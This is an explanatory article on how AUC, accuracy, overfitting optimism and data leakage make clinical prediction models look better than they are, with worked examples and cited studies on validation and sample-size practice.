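# Why AUC and accuracy figures in clinical machine-learning papers overstate real-world usefulness, and which reporting practices help

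## What do AUC and accuracy measure?

A clinical prediction model estimates the chance that a patient has a condition, or will develop one within a stated time, from information clinicians already have, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results or a scan. Models range from short regression equations to neural networks trained on whole images or heart tracings. Papers on these models usually lead with a single performance figure, most often accuracy or the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, also called AUROC or the c-statistic). Both measures have narrow definitions, and neither measures what the model would do for patients.

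Doctors use prediction models to decide whom to refer for tests, whom to watch and whom to treat. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a checklist for papers in this field, names the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease and the FRAX tool for fractures among the familiar examples. *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* (Arshi, Wynants and colleagues, 2025) estimates from a random sample of the literature that nearly 250,000 articles presenting new models had appeared by 2024. Very few models are in routine use, partly because researchers often fail to test them fairly on the patients they are meant for, according to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024). Of the 109 regression-based papers in Arshi and colleagues' sample, 80% reported how well the model separated patients with the outcome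 from patients without it, which is what AUC measures, but only 28% reported whether the predicted risks were right.

### From patient records to a decision

Researchers build a model using data from patients whose outcomes they already know, called the development data. They then run the finished model on a second group of patients, the test set, and compare its predictions with what happened. The test set should exclude patients whose data were used to build the model, because a model usually performs better on those patients than on new ones.

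ADNEX is a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had cancer. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses that test set as its running example.

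Such a model outputs a predicted risk, for example 14%. To turn that into a decision, clinicians choose a threshold and act when the risk is at or above it. A common threshold for ADNEX is 10%, at or above which surgeons would plan advanced rather than conservative surgery. Choosing 10% means accepting up to nine advanced operations on women with benign tumours for each one on a woman with cancer.

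General practice has its own thresholds. NICE's *Quality statement 3*, from the body that sets clinical standards in England, has doctors offer cholesterol-lowering medicine to adults whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 10% or more. Rules like this reach a great many people. Nearly 25 million more US adults qualify for statins under the 2026 American guideline than under its predecessor, according to ACC's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026), a report from the American College of Cardiology. (The new guideline adopted a new risk calculator but made other changes too, so the calculator does not account for the whole increase.)

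### Ten patients

Suppose a model predicts which patients on a ward will deteriorate within a day. Here are ten invented patients, in order of predicted risk.

| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 80% | 60% | 55% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 12% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| Deteriorated? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

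Four of the ten patients deteriorated, so the prevalence (the share of patients who have or develop the condition) is 40%. If the ward sets its threshold at 20%, the model flags A to E but not F to J. Sorting the patients by flag and by outcome gives the two-by-two table used to calculate all the basic measures.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 (true positives) | 2 (false positives) | 5 |
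| Not flagged | 1 (false negative) | 4 (true negatives) | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 3 of 4 (75%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, 4 of 6 (67%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, 3 of 5 (60%). Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, 3 + 4 = 7 of 10 (70%).

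Sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse because both have the number of true positives as the numerator. Sensitivity divides it by the number of patients who deteriorated, which nobody knows when an alert appears. PPV divides it by the number of patients flagged, so it is the chance that the alert a nurse is looking at is right. The measures can differ widely even for one model applied to one group of patients at one threshold. At its 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 of the 460 without, which gives a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 64%, a PPV of 72% and an accuracy of 79%.

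### What accuracy leaves out

Moving the threshold on the ten-patient ward changes every measure except one.

| Threshold | Patients flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 50% | 83% | 67% | 70% |
| 20% | 5 | 75% | 67% | 60% | 70% |
| 10% | 7 | 100% | 50% | 57% | 70% |

At a 50% threshold, the ward misses two patients who go on to deteriorate and answers one false alarm, while at 10% it misses none and answers three false alarms. Most wards would care a good deal about that difference, but the accuracy is the same because it depends only on the number of mistakes, which is three either way.

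Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, compared two hypothetical tests on 1,200 patients, 200 of whom had the disease. The first test detected 140 cases and raised 100 false alarms. The second detected 80 and raised 40. Both have an accuracy of 87%, but the first has a sensitivity of 70% and the second 40%. Which test is better depends on whether a missed case or a false alarm does more harm, and accuracy doesn't take that into account.

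The bigger problem is prevalence. Metz writes accuracy as a weighted average:

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

When a condition is rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity, and a rule that flags nobody has perfect specificity. Among 1,000 patients with a prevalence of 2%, 20 have the condition. That rule misses all 20 but is right about the other 980, so its accuracy is 98%. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% finds 16 of the 20 and correctly leaves 882 of the 980 unflagged, but its accuracy is only about 90%.

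So an accuracy figure means little until the reader knows the prevalence and can work out the accuracy of flagging nobody. In Metz's example with the two tests, that baseline was 83%, which makes 87% look much less impressive. In the ADNEX test set, where nearly half the women had cancer, it was 51%.

Accuracy also has a built-in threshold of 50%. If a patient's true risk is 30%, leaving that patient unflagged is correct seven times in ten, so flagging only patients whose risk is above 50% gives the highest accuracy. Clinicians seldom want a threshold that high. Surgeons who choose a 10% threshold for ADNEX accept more false alarms and lower accuracy in order to miss fewer cancers, and the errors behind its 79% accuracy are mostly false alarms (164, against 20 missed cancers).

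### AUC by counting pairs

AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is appealing partly because it needs no threshold. For the ten patients on the ward, AUC takes a minute to work out by hand.

Four patients deteriorated (A, C, D and G) and six did not (B, E, F, H, I and J), which makes 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one patient from each group. A pair is in the right order if the patient who deteriorated has the higher predicted risk. A outranks all six patients who did not deteriorate. C and D each outrank five, because B scores higher than both, and G outranks only H, I and J. That makes 6 + 5 + 5 + 3 = 19 of the 24 pairs in the right order, so the AUC is 0.79. A model that scored patients at random would get about half the pairs right, for an AUC of about 0.5, and a model that ranked every patient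 who deteriorated above every patient who did not would have an AUC of 1.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this reading of AUC to radiologists. In their example, one reader rated the CT scans of 109 patients with neurological problems on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". With only five ratings, many pairs are tied, and each tied pair counts as half a point. The 58 normal and 51 abnormal scans make 2,958 pairs, which score 2,642 points in total, so the AUC is 0.893. The calculation is the same when a model produces the scores and there are thousands of patients. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, tested a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. It ordered 80.8% of the pairs correctly, for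 an AUC of 0.81.

The "area" in the name comes from a graph. The threshold starts so high that the model flags nobody, then drops one patient at a time until the model flags everyone. At each step, the graph shows sensitivity on the vertical axis and the share of patients without the condition who are flagged in error (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal axis. Each patient with the condition moves the line up, and each patient without it moves the line right, until it reaches the top right corner. This line is called the receiver operating characteristic curve because, Metz explains, the "receiver" of the test's information can "operate" at any point on it by choosing a threshold.

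For the ten patients, the line goes up for A, right for B, up for C and D, right for E and F, up for G, and right for H, I and J. Each step to the right adds a strip one sixth wide and as tall as the sensitivity reached so far. The six strips have heights of 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 4.75, so the area is 4.75 ÷ 6, or 0.79, the same as the result from counting pairs.

An AUC of 0.79 means that, given a random patient with the condition and a random patient without it, the model has a 79% chance of giving the higher score to the one who has it. It does not mean that the model is right about 79% of patients, and doctors are not presented with pairs in which one patient is known to have the condition. No single AUC value counts as good in every setting. Riley and colleagues note that 0.8 might count as high where strong predictors exist, and 0.6 where prediction is harder.

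AUC does not depend on the sizes of the two groups, because each pair takes one patient from each. If each of the six patients who stayed well were replaced with a hundred identical ones, the AUC would still be 0.79, but fewer than 1% of the patients would deteriorate and nearly every flag at the 20% threshold would be a false alarm. This is why AUC is preferable to accuracy for rare conditions, and also why a model can have a high AUC and a very low PPV.

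### Rank order and nothing else

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every predicted risk on the ward by 100 turns A's 80% into 0.8% and J's 2% into 0.02%. The 19 correctly ordered pairs stay correctly ordered, so the AUC is still 0.79. But every patient's predicted risk is now far below the 20% threshold, so the model flags nobody, like the empty rule in the rare-condition example.

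Van Calster and colleagues apply the same division to ADNEX. Its AUC on the test set was 0.91, and it would stay at 0.91 if the model divided every risk estimate by 100. Every prediction would then be 1% or lower, so at a 10% threshold all 434 women with cancer would appear to need only conservative surgery. Real models are rarely wrong by a factor of 100, but smaller errors also matter when a decision depends on the risk estimate itself. To apply the statin rule, for example, a doctor has to know whether a patient's risk is above 10%, not just whether it is higher than another patient's.

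Despite these limits, Van Calster and colleagues count AUC among the few measures every evaluation should report, because a model that cannot tell patients apart is of little use. They also hold that no AUC threshold exists above which a model can be called useful.

### What "useful" means

A model is useful if clinicians make better decisions with it than they would without it and, in the end, if their patients fare better. Its usefulness therefore depends largely on what clinicians already do. Suppose the nurses on the ward were already keeping a close eye on patients A, C and D before anyone installed the model. The flags at the 20% threshold would then add only two false alarms, but the AUC and accuracy would be unchanged. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* states that, in joint replacement, a prediction does not necessarily improve care unless it does something concrete,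 such as changing a decision, saving time or preventing an error.

Calibration and net benefit come closer to measuring usefulness than AUC or accuracy do. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the observed frequency of the outcome. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients given a risk of 10% will have the condition. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with false positives weighted by their relative harm, per patient at a chosen threshold. It can be compared with the net benefit of simple policies such as treating everyone or treating no one. Researchers can calculate both measures from the test set they used for the AUC, but finding out whether a model makes patients better off requires comparing patients whose clinicians had the model with patients whose clinicians did not.

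## Why does a model score better on the patients it was built from?

Developers can most easily test a model on the patients they used to build it. The AUC from that test is called the apparent AUC, and it is usually higher than the AUC on new patients from the same population. The difference is called the model's optimism. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (Takano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) takes the term from a 1983 paper by the statistician Bradley Efron.

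### Learning from coincidence

Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each patient in the ward of ten, with heads meaning "will deteriorate". The coin has about a 5% chance of being right for eight or more of them. If the researcher tosses 20 different coins for every patient, the chance that at least one does that well is about two in three. The researcher could then call the winning coin a predictor and truthfully report an accuracy of at least 80% on these patients, although it would be right only about half the time on the next ten.

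Such a winner would be less likely with fewer coins or more patients. On a ward of 100, each coin has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being right about 80 or more patients, so even among thousands of coins, almost certainly none would do that well.

Developers have to estimate how much weight to give each predictor from a limited number of patients. Even when a predictor such as age or blood pressure is informative, its estimated weight partly reflects coincidences in those patients. This is called overfitting. It increases with the number of candidate predictors, including those the developers tried and later dropped, and decreases with the number of patients who have the outcome. A model built on 10,000 patients, of whom 20 died, has only 20 deaths to learn from. Flexible methods such as random forests and neural networks overfit more easily because they also try out combinations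 of predictors and cut-off points within them, which gives them many more chances to pick up coincidences.

Takano and colleagues fitted two models for death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 2,188 patients of whom 135 died. The model with 8 predictors had an apparent AUC of 0.819, which fell to 0.809 after a correction for optimism. The model with 17 predictors had an apparent AUC of 0.832 and a corrected AUC of 0.811. The nine extra predictors therefore raised the apparent AUC by 0.013 but the corrected AUC by only 0.002.

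Optimism can be much larger than that in small data sets. Collins and colleagues, in the first part of a BMJ series on evaluating prediction models, used records from CRASH-2, a trial in 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died in hospital within 28 days. They gave a regression model four real predictors (age, sex, blood pressure and a coma score) and ten columns of random noise. The model built on all the patients had an AUC of 0.815. The researchers then drew 500 samples at each of several sizes from 200 to 10,000 patients, rebuilt the model on each sample and measured its apparent AUC. In the small samples, the apparent AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was much too high on average. A sample of 200 has about 31 deaths, or roughly two per predictor. In the very large samples, the optimism was negligible.

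### The bootstrap correction

Developers can estimate optimism without recruiting anyone new. The standard method, the bootstrap, imitates the arrival of new patients by resampling the ones already there:

1. Build the model on all the patients and calculate its apparent AUC.
2. Draw a resample of the same size from the original patients at random, putting each patient back after each draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
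3. Repeat the whole modelling procedure on the resample to get a new, temporary model.
4. Calculate the temporary model's AUC twice, once on the resample and once on the original patients, and subtract the second figure from the first.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, average the differences, and subtract that average from the apparent AUC.

Collins and colleagues recommend at least 500 repeats. Here is an invented example, for a model with an apparent AUC of 0.86.

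| Resample | AUC on the resample | AUC on the original patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| … | … | … | … |
| Mean of 500 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

The corrected AUC is 0.86 − 0.05 = 0.81. The developers then discard the 500 temporary models and keep the one they built on all the patients.

The method works because the resample relates to the original patients roughly as the original patients relate to the population they came from. In a large data set, a resample contains only about 63% of the patients, some of them repeated. The temporary model picks up the quirks of that mixture, which the original group only partly shares. The drop in AUC from the resample to the original group therefore estimates how much of the apparent performance was coincidence.

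Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Suppose the researcher with 20 coins picks the winner first and then bootstraps only that coin. A coin has no weights to re-estimate, so its average accuracy on the resamples will match its accuracy on the original ten patients. The estimated optimism is zero, and the "corrected" accuracy is still 80%. If the researcher instead picks a new winner from all 20 coins in every resample, the winners will on average do worse on the original patients than on the resamples, and the estimated optimism will be above zero. Likewise, a team that narrows 23 candidate predictors down to 5 has to repeat the narrowing in every resample, or the correction will leave out the optimism that came from choosing the predictors.

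A corrected AUC is still an estimate. For Takano and colleagues' 17-predictor model, the most careful of their methods gave the corrected AUC a 95% interval 0.072 wide, more than three times the size of the correction. Statisticians are still working out how best to calculate such intervals.

Subtracting 0.05 from an overfitted model's AUC also doesn't change its predictions, which are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. To correct the predictions, developers use shrinkage, which means multiplying the predictor weights by a factor below 1. This pulls the predictions back towards the average. Developers can estimate the factor with the bootstrap, but the estimate is unreliable in small data sets, where shrinkage matters most.

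### One random split

Many developers simply set aside a random 30% of the patients as a test set and build the model on the other 70%. This is less rigorous than it looks because both parts come from the same source, though papers often describe them as independent.

Collins and colleagues tested splitting on the trauma data. With 200 patients in total, the model learns from 140 and is tested on the other 60, about nine of whom died. The apparent AUC on the 140 was too high. The AUC on the 60 was usually well below the 0.815 of the full-data model and varied widely from one split to the next, because 140 patients make a worse model than 200 would and nine deaths are too few to measure any model well. Setting aside only 10% for testing made the results vary even more. In the same simulations, building the model on every patient in the sample and correcting its AUC by bootstrapping came closest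 to 0.815.

When results change from one split to another, researchers can also cheat by resplitting the patients until they get a result they like, then reporting only that split.

Splitting a very large data set does no harm, because both parts are big enough and the test AUC hardly depends on the shuffle. Collins and colleagues call the split pointless, since the apparent AUC of a model built on that many patients is already close to the true value. That argument is convincing for a regression with 14 predictors, but less so for a neural network. Riley, Ensor and colleagues warn in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (2020) that machine-learning models can show high optimism even with more than 200 patients with the outcome for every candidate predictor. What counts as very large depends on how flexible the model is, and a network with millions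 of weights needs some held-out patients almost regardless of the size of the data set.

Deep learning studies rely on single splits mostly because training takes so much computing time. If one round takes days, running 500 is impractical. Collins and colleagues accept a split in that case, and also when data-sharing rules prevent two data sets from being combined, provided both parts are very large.

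### Cross-validation

Cross-validation holds out each patient once for testing. With 1,000 patients split into five groups (called folds) of 200, developers build a temporary model on four folds, measure its AUC on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. The average of the five AUCs is the estimate for the final model, which is built on all 1,000 patients. Developers usually use five or ten folds. Repeating the process with different random folds and averaging the results makes the estimate more stable.

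Cross-validation often performs about as well as the bootstrap, and with five folds it builds the model 5 times instead of 500. As with the bootstrap, each round has to repeat every modelling step, here without the held-out fold.

### How tuning brings optimism back

Most machine-learning methods have settings that the developers choose, such as how deep a decision tree can grow. To find the best values, which is called tuning, developers often try, say, 50 combinations, cross-validate each one and keep the combination with the highest AUC. This is a sensible way to choose settings, but reporting the winning AUC as the model's performance is misleading.

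Suppose all 50 combinations are equally good, with a true AUC of 0.75, and chance typically shifts each cross-validated estimate up or down by 0.02. If those errors were independent, the highest of the 50 estimates would average about 0.795. In practice the errors tend to be correlated because every combination is tested on the same folds, so the inflation is smaller, but the bias is still upward. Although no model was trained on the fold it was tested on, the held-out patients' results were used to pick the winner, so those patients no longer count as new.

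Nested cross-validation solves this by putting one cross-validation inside another. With 1,000 patients in five outer folds, the developers set aside the first fold of 200 and run a complete five-fold cross-validation on the other 800 to choose among the 50 combinations. They then rebuild the model on all 800 with the winning settings and measure its AUC on the 200 patients they set aside, who played no part in choosing those settings. They do the same for the other four outer folds and average the five results.

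The five rounds may well produce different settings, which is fine because the average estimates how well the whole procedure performs, tuning included. To get the final model, the developers run the tuning once more on all 1,000 patients. The drawback is the extra computation. Ordinary tuning in this example requires building 250 models, while the nested version requires 1,255 before work on the final model begins. Bootstrapping with the tuning repeated in every resample deals with the same problem but takes even more computation.

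### How many patients are enough?

These methods all measure optimism after a model is built, but developers can also limit it beforehand by collecting data from enough patients. The old rule of thumb was ten patients with the outcome per predictor. Riley and colleagues replaced it with four criteria for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. Developers calculate the sample size for each criterion and use the largest.

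Their example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure in pregnancy that affects about 5% of women in the setting they consider. An existing model has an AUC of 0.71, and researchers want a better one with up to 30 candidate parameters. (A parameter is one weight in the equation. A predictor with three categories, such as tumour grade, needs two.)

| Criterion | Women needed |
|---|---|
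| Estimate the overall share of women with the condition to within 5 percentage points | 73 |
| Keep the average error in predicted risk to 5 percentage points | 544 |
| Keep the optimism in a measure of overall fit, which runs from 0 to 1, to 0.05 | about 1,800 |
| Keep overfitting so low that the weights need shrinking by only 10% | 5,249 |

Riley and colleagues give the figures of 544 and 5,249, and the other two follow from the same set of formulas. The shrinkage criterion usually decides the matter. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models*, write it as

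n = p ÷ [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R² ÷ S)]

Here p is the number of candidate parameters, S is the target shrinkage factor, and R² (the Cox-Snell version) measures how much of the variation in outcomes the model explains. At a prevalence of 5%, this R² cannot exceed 0.33. If we cautiously assume the new model reaches 15% of that maximum, R² is 0.05. With p = 30 and S = 0.9, the logarithm is −0.0572 and the denominator is 0.00572, so n is 5,249 women, of whom about 263 would develop pre-eclampsia. Cutting the candidate parameters to 20 reduces n to 3,500.

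That works out at 8.75 women with the condition per candidate parameter, so the old rule of ten would have been slightly too strict. Another of their examples requires 25.5 per parameter, far more than the old rule did.

Pavlou and colleagues tested the formula on simulated data and found that it works well when the true AUC is below 0.8. Above that, it gives samples that are too small, by at least half at 0.85 and by a factor of two at 0.90. In one example with an expected AUC of 0.89, the formula gave 620 patients and simulation gave 1,310. Developers also have to guess the model's AUC beforehand, and *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) points out that too high a guess leads to too small a sample. So a team that bases its guess on an earlier paper's inflated AUC will recruit too few patients and end up with an inflated AUC of its own.

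These formulas are for regression. In the three case studies compared in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning models needed on average 5 to 10 times as many patients. Estimates varied widely between methods, and even for plain logistic regression they ranged from 200 to 6,000 patients in one case, so a calculated minimum is a rough guide.

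Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, reviewed 152 machine-learning models from 2018 and 2019. They found that 56% fell short of even the old rule, having fewer than ten patients with the outcome per candidate parameter, and that 39% of the studies handled overfitting improperly.

Some teams calculate whether their sample is large enough but count only the predictors left after selection. *Peripheral blood T-lymphocyte subsets provide prediction of early postoperative recurrence* describes a lung cancer model developed on 670 patients, 136 of whom had a recurrence. Its developers started with 23 candidate predictors, which gives 5.9 recurrences per candidate. They then used the same data to narrow the list to 5, calculated 27.2 recurrences per remaining predictor and concluded that the sample was adequate. With the model strength they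 assumed (an R² of 0.15), the shrinkage formula gives 275 patients for 5 predictors and at least 1,262 for 23. They selected predictors with LASSO, which also shrinks the weights. This may help, but Riley and colleagues caution that it offers no guarantee. *Development and internal–external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, on coronary artery disease, counts all 32 candidate parameters before any selection. Its developers calculated a minimum of 1,756 patients and had 2,067. But they too relied on a regression formula for a machine-learning model, so their true minimum was probably higher.

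### Only the same population

Suppose a team makes no mistakes in internal validation and reports a corrected AUC of 0.81. That figure is a fair estimate for new patients like those in the development data, from the same hospitals and years, with the same tests and record-keeping. The bootstrap, cross-validation and random splits all draw their test patients from that one pool, so they can't measure how the model would do elsewhere. Mansmann and Ön (2025) write in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* that internal validation assesses reproducibility and overfitting, and that testing whether a model generalizes requires patients from another place or time.

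Developers with data from several places can partly test how a model performs on patients from elsewhere by holding out a whole hospital or region at a time instead of a random fold. Collins and colleagues describe a model for deterioration in adults with covid-19, developed on 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK. When the model was built on eight regions and tested on the ninth, its AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 whichever region was held out. That is reassuring about the UK during that period, but it doesn't show how the model would perform in other countries or later years.

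Resampling also cannot detect a fault that runs through the whole data set. If the records contain information that doctors would not have at the bedside, every resample contains it too. The temporary models use it on both the resamples and the original patients, so the difference between the two AUCs stays small and the corrected AUC is still too high.

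## How do the answers leak into the test?

Cross-validation and the bootstrap give fair estimates only if the model has no information about the test patients that a clinician would lack when using it. Data leakage occurs when the model does have such information, either because it reached the model during development or because the records contain something that would not exist yet at the bedside. Leakage raises the reported AUC without making the model any better on the ward.

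*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) was the first broad count of leakage across the sciences. It covered 22 papers from 17 fields in which researchers had checked their own field's literature for errors. Leakage turned up in all 22, and 294 of the papers checked had errors of some kind. By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

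Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, since they did not draw a sample and most of the reviews checked only the text of papers, not the code. The total also depends on which reviews had been done, and 156 of the 648 papers come from a single review of legal research. In medicine, the affected share ranges from 18 of 122 papers in one neuroimaging review to 21 of 24 in a review of models for predicting preterm birth. Kapoor and Narayanan also define leakage broadly, counting papers that tested a model on its own development data.

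### The same patient on both sides

A brain MRI scan yields dozens of slices, so a researcher with 100 scans can treat them as several thousand images. Suppose each scan gives 50 slices and the researcher puts a random 20% of all the slices in the test set. The chance that a given patient has no slices in the test set is about one in 70,000, so practically every patient has slices in both the training and test sets. Slices from one head look alike and share a diagnosis, so a network that only recognises the head will get the diagnosis right.

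In *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, Young, Gates and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 studies. The clearest evidence they cite is from Yagis and colleagues, who split the same set of scans by slice and then by patient. Accuracy was 94% when they split by slice and 66% when they split by patient.

The other studies fit that pattern. Mean accuracy was 79% in the 27 studies that clearly split by patient, 91% in the 11 with vague descriptions, and 97% in the 6 with probable leakage. These groups also differ in their data and methods, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. Young and colleagues report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 67% in 2016–2019 to under 10% in 2022–2023. The early figure is two studies out of three, which makes the improvement less certain, though 71% of the recent studies did split by patient.

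The same mistake occurs with microscope images. A standard malaria data set has 27,558 images of blood cells from about 200 patients' slides, or roughly 140 cells per slide. According to *MalariaNet*, researchers usually split it at random by cell, which can put cells from one slide in both the training and test sets, even though every file name contains the slide's identifier.

### Preparing the data before splitting it

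When few patients have the condition, developers often oversample, which means adding artificial patients who have it. A popular method, SMOTE, takes a patient with the condition, finds a similar one who also has it, and creates a record somewhere between the two. If developers do this before splitting the data, a real patient can end up in the test set while records blended from that patient are in the development data.

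Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, measured the effect of oversampling before the split using 10,000 records of random numbers, 10% of which they labelled positive at random. The data contained no pattern to learn, and the model's AUC was 0.49 without oversampling and 0.48 with SMOTE applied after the split. With SMOTE applied before the split, the AUC was 0.95.

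Vandewiele and colleagues then examined papers that used a public database of 300 recordings of electrical activity in the uterus, 38 of them from women who went on to give birth early. The papers reported near-perfect prediction of early birth, and 11 appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data into training and test sets. They rebuilt each of the 11 models twice, once with oversampling before the split and once with it after. Six of the papers had reported an AUC for the full set of recordings.

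| Model in the original paper | Published AUC | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (2013) | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| AdaBoost (2015) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Random forest (2015) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Support vector machine (2016) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Neural network (2016) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis (2018) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

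Vandewiele and colleagues could get near the published figures only by oversampling before splitting the data into training and test sets. This is strong but indirect evidence that the original papers made the same error. A reviewer of their study remarked that the error was quite obvious, but the reviewers of 11 papers had missed it.

Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, repeated the comparison on 15 data sets of measurements taken from medical scans and found AUCs up to 0.34 too high. In simulations, the inflation grew by roughly 0.10 for each additional healthy patient per ill patient. Only 5 of the 34 papers from 2023 found in a search for resampling in this field appeared to have made the mistake.

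Choosing predictors before splitting the data also inflates test results, because the choice depends partly on patients who will later be in the test set. In *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth*, Hornaday, Werbicki and colleagues (2025) used data on the activity of thousands of genes in the blood of 165 pregnant women. When they picked the genes whose activity differed between early and full-term births in all the women and only then split the data, a neural network had an AUC of 0.85. When they picked the genes afresh inside each training fold, the AUC fell to about 0.55, and on women from another city it was 0.52. They had made the first analysis by mistake, and a reviewer of an earlier submission caught the error.

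Some leakage does little harm. Rescaling all the measurements before splitting the data is strictly speaking leakage, but Demircioğlu did it because earlier evidence indicated that it causes little bias. Rescaling doesn't use the outcomes, whereas oversampling and most methods of choosing predictors do.

Leakage can also change which model looks best. *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification* describes models that sort social media posts into six categories, scored on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and PPV. When the developers cut up the posts and oversampled before splitting the data, XGBoost, a flexible tree-based method, scored 0.96 and logistic regression 0.69. Without leakage, the scores were 0.67 and 0.66. Kapoor and Narayanan found the same thing in research on predicting civil wars, where complex models no longer beat logistic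 regression once they corrected the errors. Flexible models benefit more from leakage, so when a paper reports that machine learning easily beats regression, it is worth checking how the data were split.

### Predictors that come after the outcome

Even when the training and test data are properly separated, the answers can leak in through a predictor that reveals the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. Treatments often cause this problem. For example, the first sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, included antibiotic orders among its predictors.

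Diagnosis codes are a less obvious case. Hospitals record diagnoses using International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes, largely for billing, and finalise them only after discharge. Suppose a patient comes in with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, develops septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. On the first day, only the abdominal pain could be coded, but the final list includes the shock and the arrest.

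Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how much those final codes reveal. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a free database of records from a Boston hospital, and 2.0% of the admissions ended in death. They split the admissions by date and removed from the test set anyone who also appeared in the development data, so the split was sound. Then they built three models to predict death in hospital from the codes alone, with no vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. The AUCs were 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost and 0.971 for a random forest. Published models that used far more information about the same patients did worse.

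The logistic regression shows which codes produced the AUC. A code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, one for brain death by 113 and one for palliative care by 98. Brain death is legally death in the United States, so that code records the outcome rather than predicting it. Some leaks are much harder to spot. A minor injury to the surface of the eye was the 17th most important code in the XGBoost model, and Ramadan and colleagues suspect that staff record such minor problems mainly when a patient is doing well.

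They also checked how often other researchers make this mistake. Starting from the most cited papers per year, they collected 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome within a single hospital admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that admission as predictors. The documentation of both databases warns against this.

Ramadan and colleagues did not rebuild the 37 models, so nobody knows how much each one gained from the leak. A team that used the codes only to identify long-standing conditions such as diabetes probably gained little, since doctors would have known about those anyway. The review also covers only one family of databases. The researchers suspect that private hospital data are at least as bad, because outsiders cannot inspect them, but acknowledge that they have no evidence.

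### Shortcuts in images

Image models can predict the diagnosis from features of a picture that have nothing to do with the disease, a problem called shortcut learning. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists hospital-specific markers and differences in image resolution among the possible cues.

Suppose 90% of the patients with a disease had their X-rays at hospital A, and 90% of the patients without it had theirs at hospital B. A model that detects only the hospital gives every A image a high score and every B image a low one. Among all pairs of one patient with the disease and one without, it ranks 81% correctly and ties on another 18%. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.90. A random split will not expose the problem, because the test set has the same mixture of hospitals.

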